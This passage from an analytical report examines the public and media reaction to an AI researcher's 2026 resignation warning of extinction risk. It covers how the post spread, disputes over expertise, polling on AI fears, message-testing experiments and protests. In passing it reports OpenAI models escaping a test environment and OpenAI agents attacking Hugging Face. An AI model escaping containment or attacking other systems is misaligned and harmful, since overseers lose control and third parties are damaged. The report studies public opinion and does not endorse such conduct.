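Evan Hubinger then replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Accounts differ on when he replied. The L.A. Times columnist wrote that the replies started within minutes, while Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, dates Hubinger's to the following day. X's post ID numbers, which encode the time, show a gap of 83 minutes, and by then it was already 9 September in Europe.

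Another safety researcher at Anthropic backed Coxon that night, as did Joe Benton, who had left the company's safety team for METR in late August. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Benton as calling the account "broadly accurate".

#### 9 to 14 September

Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox News on Wednesday, and Coxon also appeared on CNN, CBS and MS NOW. In Britain, Geoffrey Hinton defended Hubinger's figure on the BBC's *Newsnight*. *Prospect* reports that the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god."

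By then other people were spreading the story for their own reasons. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* names among them the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the commentators Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball, who disagree on most other issues. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that within days the singer Sheryl Crow had mentioned the resignation on Instagram and the gossip site TMZ had asked the actor Matt Damon about extinction.

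Amodei published his essay on slowing down on Saturday the 12th. A day later he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column, gives more of his answer to the presenter Anderson Cooper. Amodei said that Coxon had criticised the dynamics of the whole industry, not Anthropic, and that there was some chance, but not a very high one, that things would go wrong. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Coxon's opening post, in which he called both companies irresponsible. Amodei also wanted to keep training models, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban.

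On Monday Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, told LessWrong readers to drop everything because this was "the kind of chance we have dreamed of".

X's counter rose quickly and then almost stopped. The figure for 12 September comes from a copy of the post embedded in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (Geudens, 2026).

| Date | Views of the first post | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
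| 9 September, after 24 hours | More than 90 million | Kleine Zeitung |
| 10 September | More than 100 million | Lichtenberg |
| 11 September | More than 150 million | L.A. Times |
| 12 September | 167 million | Geudens |
| 13 September | 169 million | paddo |

The counter later reached 171 million, so more than half of the views came in the first day. Kleine Zeitung wrongly wrote that 171 million people had read the post. X counts a view when the post appears on someone's screen, whether or not that person reads it, and can count the same person several times.

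Coxon's deadline was "by the end of the decade", which leaves about four years, but TRT Haber told Turkish readers that the danger lay within ten years.

### Why this warning spread

Others had given similar warnings before Coxon. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning got about one million views. The economics writer Noah Smith lists several more such departures in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* and admits he isn't sure why Coxon's warning spread.

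Being an insider cannot be the reason, because the others were insiders too, and Hinton and Leike were far more senior. It might have helped that Coxon helped to make the models more capable, since people might expect Leike and Sharma, who worked on safety, to worry.

Coxon also gave up money. Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Free Press Journal, citing an interview with Axios, reports that he left after four. Critics say he had been there less than two months. The sacrifice supports his sincerity, and so does his continued ownership of OpenAI shares, which could lose value if people believe him. But the sacrifice can't explain most of the post's spread, since the post had already passed 100 million views when Free Press Journal reported what he had told Axios. Kokotajlo had also risked far more in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not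 to criticise OpenAI, apparently at the cost of shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. His departure made news but got far less attention than Coxon's.

Recent events are a more likely explanation. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the public was more receptive by September than it had been to earlier warnings, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and its models had solved a famous problem in mathematics. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, similarly thinks that the public had changed more than the message. This would explain why Coxon reached so many more people than Sharma, who left before that summer.

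In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing development after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment. The letter made far less impression than one man's warning had. Reporters can interview one man more easily than a group of 1,100, though, and the signatories asked for tools for "deliberately pacing" development, which is not alarming language.

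Lichtenberg and paddo both stress that Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. paddo claims that earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies, though Altman did reply to Leike in 2024, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. But no head of alignment had ever replied to a resignation by saying that AI might kill everyone and giving a probability. Coxon had just claimed that senior people hid their fears, and Hubinger's reply, which came within an hour and a half, seemed to prove it. Zvi Mowshowitz called the result a preference cascade, in which people keep a belief to themselves until they see others admit to it, and then many speak at once.

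Hubinger's reply was also the source of the "10%" in the headlines, since Coxon had given no probability. But the thread was already spreading when Hubinger replied, and some colleagues may have spoken up because it was. X's records could partly settle how much their agreement mattered. If they show that the post spread steadily for 83 minutes and then much faster, colleagues' agreement accounts for much of its reach.

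#### Was it a campaign?

Coxon's critics think organised promotion explains the whole affair. Ben Goertzel, who has argued with AI pessimists for decades, makes the fullest case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He writes that Coxon's worries did not come from his work. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that reportedly took money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel believes that Coxon followed the effective altruists' advice to join the big laboratories and change them from within, and then chose his moment to speak out. Townhall reported that an employee of Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's grant-making organisation, was the 14th person to repost the thread.

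Part of this is right, since Coxon had read Bostrom at school and had help with his announcement. When Baier asked him on Fox whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered "Not at all", which fits poorly with asking ten people to share his posts. According to Althouse's *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), the Washington Post reported a narrower denial, that he had not worked with any organisations to promote the announcement. The narrower denial could be true if he approached people as friends.

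The evidence that Coxon joined the companies as an activist is much weaker. A former colleague at OpenAI described him to Hindustan Times as a "normal researcher", and he wasn't known for being vocal about safety. A friend who thought pretraining was dangerous had tried to persuade him to leave it, but he stayed. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, and Townhall concedes that its findings do not disprove what he said.

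Promotion also does not explain how widely the post spread. Kokotajlo's follower count is about 0.03% of the final view count. Lambert thinks that Coxon probably asked safety groups for help, which he calls normal practice, and that nobody involved expected the result. Campaigners had promoted *AI 2027* and the Yudkowsky and Soares book at least as carefully. Their help with the post probably mattered most in the first few minutes, when a post from an obscure account can easily go unnoticed.

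Luck may have played a larger part than these explanations account for. In an experiment published in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts offered the same songs to separate groups of listeners, who could see what others in their own group had downloaded. Very good songs seldom failed and very bad ones seldom succeeded, but a song in between could be a hit in one group and a flop in another. If posts behave like songs, the same post by Coxon, with the same friends, might have reached five million people on another try. The best guess is that the summer's events made a success possible and Hubinger's answer made it much bigger, but we can't tell from one case how much each contributed.

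### Whom reporters treated as experts

Many critics thought journalists had asked the wrong people. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained to Prospect about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She said reporters were amazed by anyone from the industry, whether an enthusiast or a pessimist, and either ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warned that regulating for a fantasy about the future means losing sight of who holds power now. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, went further, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, because most of their predictions have been wrong.

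Lambert, who trains language models, half agrees. He thinks many employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy" that distorts their sense of what is coming. But he also says they have repeatedly forecast AI's abilities better than he has. Ball's complaint about failed predictions does not fit that record very well, though the record covers only predictions about what the models can do, not about how they will affect society.

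A narrower objection is that people who warn of extinction lack the relevant expertise. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees with Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. It adds that they assign probabilities to things nobody has a framework for estimating. Someone who predicts that an AI will kill everyone with a virus is making a claim about biology as well as software, and three years of work on pretraining don't provide expertise in biology.

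Some reporters repeated the claims too readily. Wired ran a headline about "Crunch Time for Humanity". Marcus, quoted in Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), told Anderson Cooper that AI was "not going to kill all humans by 2030". The media columnist in the Fox article admitted that journalists covering the story had little idea how serious the threat was. Cooper's question to Amodei was still a good one, because it drew out an answer much milder than the headlines.

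The critics exaggerated as well. Bode's *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) accuses the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Coxon's thread was not about awareness, and Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* said that the danger did not depend on consciousness and also set out the critics' case. Nobody seems to have counted how often reporters quoted critics that September. The older finding that journalists prefer industry experts makes Bender's complaint plausible, but it is based on mostly cheerful coverage.

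Insiders may know little about what AI will do, but they know things about their own companies that outsiders cannot. Much of Coxon's thread concerned what his colleagues believed and how the two companies behaved, and he had worked with those colleagues for three years. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do any time soon, but still called the thread a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on the companies. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence was even better evidence, as Stanciuc points out, because he was describing the state of his own work.

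Even this kind of testimony needs follow-up questions. Coxon told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals, but that he worried about where competitive pressure would lead. That claim is much weaker than "neither company is acting responsibly", and it reached far fewer people. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said that people close to the technology tend to grow more worried as they become more senior. He is well placed to notice this pattern, but a reporter could ask whether less worried colleagues had moved to other teams. Coxon probably knows no more than a well-read viewer about whether an engineered virus could kill everyone, so a virologist is the person to interview about that.

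## What the public believes and what changes its mind

In the three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, at least five national polls asked Americans about AI, and the results made frightening headlines. Public First, a London firm working for Politico, surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Between 29 May and 3 June, The Argument, an American magazine, had asked 3,008 registered voters whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 27% said it was (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

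The two polls used different questions, so they don't show that the summer's warnings more than doubled the public's fear. Where pollsters repeated the same question, most of the change came before September.

### What Americans say they fear

The 63% includes people with very different views. In the Public First poll, 17% thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate answers, the headline number would have been 37%. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, published by Common Dreams, quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Strictly, anyone who sees even a small risk thinks that it could. The Common Dreams headline also turned a judgement about risk into a fear.

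Quinnipiac University instead asked 1,202 adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its poll from 24 to 27 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Together that is 73%, but the wording "could potentially" means a person can be somewhat concerned without expecting anything to happen.

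Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac asked them to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. YouGov's interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September found the same ranking. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking studied 16 worries about AI and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

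Public concern about AI includes ordinary worries about work. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. KSAT's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said that "people relate to that".

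People who are more familiar with AI seem to worry more about extinction, which gives little support to the hope that familiarity will calm the public. In a YouGov poll from late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of adults were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In April 2023 the figures were 63% among people who used AI tools often and 37% among those who never did. Age may explain part of this, because young people use AI more and also worry more about extinction. People can also overrate their own knowledge.

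About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone believe it, while 26% called the warnings marketing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible, because a person may consider an executive sincere and still not want that executive in charge.

### Most of the change came before September

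Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) to 43% of 1,989 adults on 20 November (YouGov, 2023), and to 36% in late 2024. YouGov reported that concern increased during 2025.

The recovery has differed by political ideology. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Two dates cannot show when liberals became more concerned, and a reader in September 2026 could easily have attributed the change to that month's events.

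Answers to a question that Pew Research Center asks every year make that unlikely. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited, taken from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

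| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The national figure has hardly moved since 2023 because the parties moved in opposite directions. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it changed little among moderates in both parties. Pew did its latest interviews from 22 to 28 June 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026), ten weeks before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have caused the shift.

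Other polls from before September show the same pattern. From 18 February to 1 March 2026, YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 citizens about the danger that any technology, not just AI, would end the human race. 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI in October 2025. This fits Pew's results, in which the two parties were level that year before switching places.

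Two pollsters repeated a question soon enough to give some idea of whether the events of September 2026 changed opinion. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on calls to 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 55% thought that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In late September, after the resignation, the television interviews and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, the share was 53%. Given the two polls' margins of error, the true share could have risen by up to about three points since March, but not by another 11.

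In an Ipsos poll for Reuters over the four days ending on 20 September, 39% of 1,277 adults said that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was the highest share since Ipsos began asking the question in March. But if the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

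Neither question mentions extinction, so fear of it could have grown without showing up in the answers. The questions also don't measure how much people were thinking about AI. Since 69% of the Ipsos sample had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, the affair may have changed what people talked about more than what they believed.

Nearly all of this polling is American, and Americans are unusually worried. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. The question was about everyday AI, so the answers are a poor guide to how many Koreans expect extinction. Worry has been growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published during the warnings of September 2026.

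### Why the headline figures differ

Anyone who wants to argue that the public is terrified, or that it is calm, can find a poll to quote.

| Fieldwork | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Autumn 2025 | Adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
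| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The same voters | AI is one of their two most important issues | 6% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Survey questions about how concerned people are and how likely they think a risk is measure different things. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 42% were concerned about it. Some of those who thought it likely but weren't concerned presumably trusted God's judgement or saw no point in worrying. For AI the two answers happened to be close, at 44% likely and 46% concerned.

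Even questions that use the word "likely" get inconsistent answers. The 53% in the table, from a Yahoo/YouGov poll reported by Android Central, is almost twice the figure The Argument got about eight months later. One poll covered all adults and the other registered voters, and "destroy humanity" may sound less final than "go extinct". It is hard to say how much of the gap these differences explain, but it would be surprising if a quarter of the country had become less worried about AI in the meantime, given what every other trend shows.

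Poll results depend heavily on the answers offered. In March 2026, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About a week later, YouGov's *AI* (2026) gave 1,099 citizens a list of ten feelings and let them tick as many as they liked. 47% ticked "concerned", 54% "cautious" and 23% "scared". Quinnipiac polls by telephone and YouGov online, which may explain some of the difference, but a list also lets people choose a word that fits their feelings better.

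Offering a middle option has a similar effect. In a CNN poll from September 2026, about three quarters of Americans said the growth of AI left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026). A middle option could explain much of the difference from Pew's 52% in June, because 37% of Pew's respondents chose "equally concerned and excited". If they had been forced to pick a side and had split evenly, Pew's figure would have been about 70%.

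Conditions inside a question can have the same effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that half of them thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects proper safeguards can agree with that without being worried.

Polls that ask people whether they agree with a statement have another problem, because the statement supplies the argument. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. Kestin and Soares, who cite both polls, also put the statement to their own audience at Harvard, and 93% agreed before the talk began.

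Poll wording does not always have the effect critics suspect. In its first extinction poll, in April 2023, YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about the end of the human race. After critics pointed this out, YouGov ran the poll again a few days later without that lead-in. This time it asked first about extinction in general, included eight other causes, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. 10% chose that option, but the result was again 46%.

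In that second poll, 43% of people were concerned about the end of the human race before the poll named any causes. Yet when it asked about nine possible causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, 66% about a world war, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change and 46% about AI, which ranked fifth. Anyone worried about nuclear extinction should logically be worried about extinction. Naming a cause apparently brings to mind a danger people were not thinking about, so part of the concern in any poll about AI and extinction comes from the question.

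Of the voters The Argument surveyed, 25% thought AI extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues, while only about 2% thought it likely and did. Some of the 25% may not have considered the question before. Others may expect extinction centuries from now, since the question had no deadline. Jain suspects that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. The spring YouGov poll fits this, since 61% expected AI to affect society a lot but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives that much.

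Support for slowing AI down is easier to establish, because polls find it under many different wordings. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. In the Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Public First found 48% in favour of pausing and 31% in favour of carrying on, and Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards even if they delay development. But CBS News reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, and that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. It may be impossible to slow AI down and still develop it faster than China.

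### Testing the effect of headlines

Polls can show that opinions changed, but not why. To find the cause, researchers have to show a message to some people and not to others, then compare the opinions of the two groups. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

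They randomly divided each sample into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with an opening paragraph. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All the headlines came from real articles, but they used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines differed between groups in subject but not in tone.

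In the first study, participants then rated how far AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each harm. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this mixed two judgements, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

The table shows the average difference, in points on the rating scale, between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

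| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
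| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading five frightening headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising their average rating by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and could be due to chance.

If extinction warnings distracted people from present harms, the seven differences for immediate harm should be negative. Six are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The seventh, −0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed statistical significance, but the effect disappeared in the larger third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

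This is decent evidence against the simple version of the distraction claim, that hearing about extinction makes a person care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, because an editor who puts Coxon on the front page has to leave something else off it, whereas participants who read about extinction did not miss five other articles as a result. Hoes and Gilardi also questioned each person only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week, or what two years of such headlines would do. And by 2024 most participants, including many in the control group, had probably met the idea already, which would make any effect of five more headlines look small. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, saying that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" take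 attention away from present ones.

### An hour with a persuasive speaker

The Harvard talk in March 2026 was a much stronger intervention. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and audience questions took about 13 more. Before and after the event, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the risk.

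The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people with matched answers, most chose the same range again, 29 chose a higher one, and 6 chose a lower one. The less people said they had known beforehand, the more their answers changed.

| Had previously heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
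| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, but by the end of the evening the newcomers were more worried than the experts. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Whoever is right about AI, that is a little worrying, because they had heard only 13 minutes of argument and a discussion.

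There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. People who choose to attend a talk about human extinction are not typical of the public, as this audience's high starting average confirms. About 180 people attended, and half of them are missing from the matched results. Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study with Kestin, who moderated the event, so both had an interest in its success. They did publish the unflattering result for experts, and the answers were anonymous, but people who have just applauded a speaker may still want to agree with him.

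Most of the ranges were 15 or 20 points wide, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from their midpoints, so someone who went from 59% to 61% counted as having moved 20 points. They also waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had known before it. Listeners who had just learned a lot might well have decided that they had known only a little before, and that alone would produce some of the pattern in the table.

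Above all, there was no control group. Without a comparison with people who heard an equally good speaker argue that the danger is exaggerated, we can't tell whether the case for extinction is especially persuasive or whether newcomers tend to move towards the view of any speaker they hear.

### Whether promises of abundance change minds

Researchers have tested the utopian narrative much less than the extinction narrative. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about AI's benefits, but their article reports only the effects of the extinction headlines.

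Many people believe a modest version of the promise. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll of autumn 2025, 60% thought it likely that AI would become advanced enough to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. In the same sample, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 13% thought both likely. The Future of Life Institute likewise found that majorities considered the benefits of very advanced AI a good reason to develop it, and that majorities also considered the risks a good reason not to. Andreessen's argument that delay is a moral failing has some support too. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI.

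The closest thing to an experiment on this is a small test in YouGov's second poll of April 2023, which asked people whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov randomly assigned each person one of three wordings. With no arguments, 57% supported a pause. When the question mentioned the technology leaders' open letter and their fears, 61% did. When it also included the critics' reply that AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits", 60% did. Only about 330 people saw each version, so the test could easily have missed a five-point effect, and one clause is a poor test of a narrative that fills whole manifestos.

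## How the narratives entered politics and government

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI slowed down, but few voters rank it among their most important issues, so politicians can usually ignore that opinion. They have more reason to act when voters protest or change their votes, or when people they already listen to persuade them in private. So far, people who fear extinction from AI have had more success persuading politicians than organizing large protests.

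### Why few people act on warnings of extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ask why years of prominent warnings produced no mass movement. They share the fear themselves and want to find messages that work. They blame three features of human psychology:

- People avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people cling to the views they already hold, so they dismiss the message.
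- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic.
- People engage most with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The first explanation is the weakest, because a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce a classic result of terror management theory, and because fear of nuclear war brought huge crowds onto the streets in the early 1980s. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many people then remembered the Second World War, and that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If this explains the protests, the obstacle is unfamiliarity with the threat rather than the thought of death, and frightening incidents involving real AI systems should make extinction warnings more effective.

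An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A message scored well if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

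In a test like this, some theme has to come last, even if all six would persuade people to protest. The participants also only compared sentences and did not have to act. A March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British group, comes closer to measuring action. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, reports that the trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

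More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signatures are better evidence than stated intentions, but the post doesn't break them down by message. The two studies' results also differ on jobs, which ranked first in America but did only moderately well in Britain. Extinction ranked last in both, although the studies used different methods in different countries. According to its funding request, Manifund's *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, the Lab had hoped to run a matching American experiment, but the LessWrong post says no representative American study of this kind exists.

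### The protests of 2026

The events of 2026, above all the attack by OpenAI's agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation, were a rough test of whether unfamiliarity was the obstacle. Protests about extinction grew. PauseAI's largest demonstration until then, in London in February, drew about 300 people. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) put the group's November march at roughly 1,000, though Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported only "hundreds". Marchers told reporters they feared human extinction, and one wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems. If the higher figure is right, attendance more than tripled in nine months, but 1,000 people is still a small crowd for London.

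Other AI protests that autumn had wider aims.

| Date in 2026 | Organiser and place | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | PauseAI, London | Pause advanced AI | About 300 |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable, 50 American cities and campuses | Freeze AI development until there are rules | About two dozen at OpenAI's office; no national total |
| November | Parents' groups, seven American cities | Keep Google's AI out of schools | No figure |
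| 21 November | PauseAI UK, London | Pause advanced AI | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |
| 5 December | Pull the Plug, London | Stop building data centres | No figure |

Climate activists, civil-rights leaders and trade unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August, a few weeks before Coxon resigned, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Its sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes AI insiders' warnings of extinction. Irreplaceable's partners include Stop the AI Race, but also the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United. Many of the people who turned up had grievances other than extinction. Outside OpenAI's office, protesters held signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In Colorado, organisers talked about the climate, cheating at college, and programmers who can't find work after graduating, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence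 freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.

Opposition to data centres is much larger. The LessWrong post counts over 800 community groups in 49 states and says local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. It contrasts PauseAI's 300 marchers with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that drew more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a project.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because signing is easier than marching. The gap may also have a cause that has little to do with the psychology of death. A town council can refuse a data centre a building permit, and residents can go to its meetings. People who fear superintelligence would have to stop several companies and at least two governments, none of which holds public meetings on the subject. Even someone convinced by the extinction argument could reasonably decide to spend their time opposing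 a local data centre instead.

Parents could also influence decisions about AI in schools. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) reports that New York City imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many elementary and middle school students, and that Google agreed to turn off its AI tools in schools unless administrators turn them on. Concern for children is enough to explain both measures without the extinction narrative.

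Trippenbach and colleagues were therefore mostly right that leading with extinction doesn't persuade crowds. The LessWrong post also argues against leading with extinction, but it reports that the campaign group ControlAI used the argument successfully on politicians. ControlAI's three-person team persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures in public. The argument can work in an hour's meeting with someone who has time to ask questions and the power to propose a law, even if it fails in a petition drive.

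### The attack on Sam Altman's home

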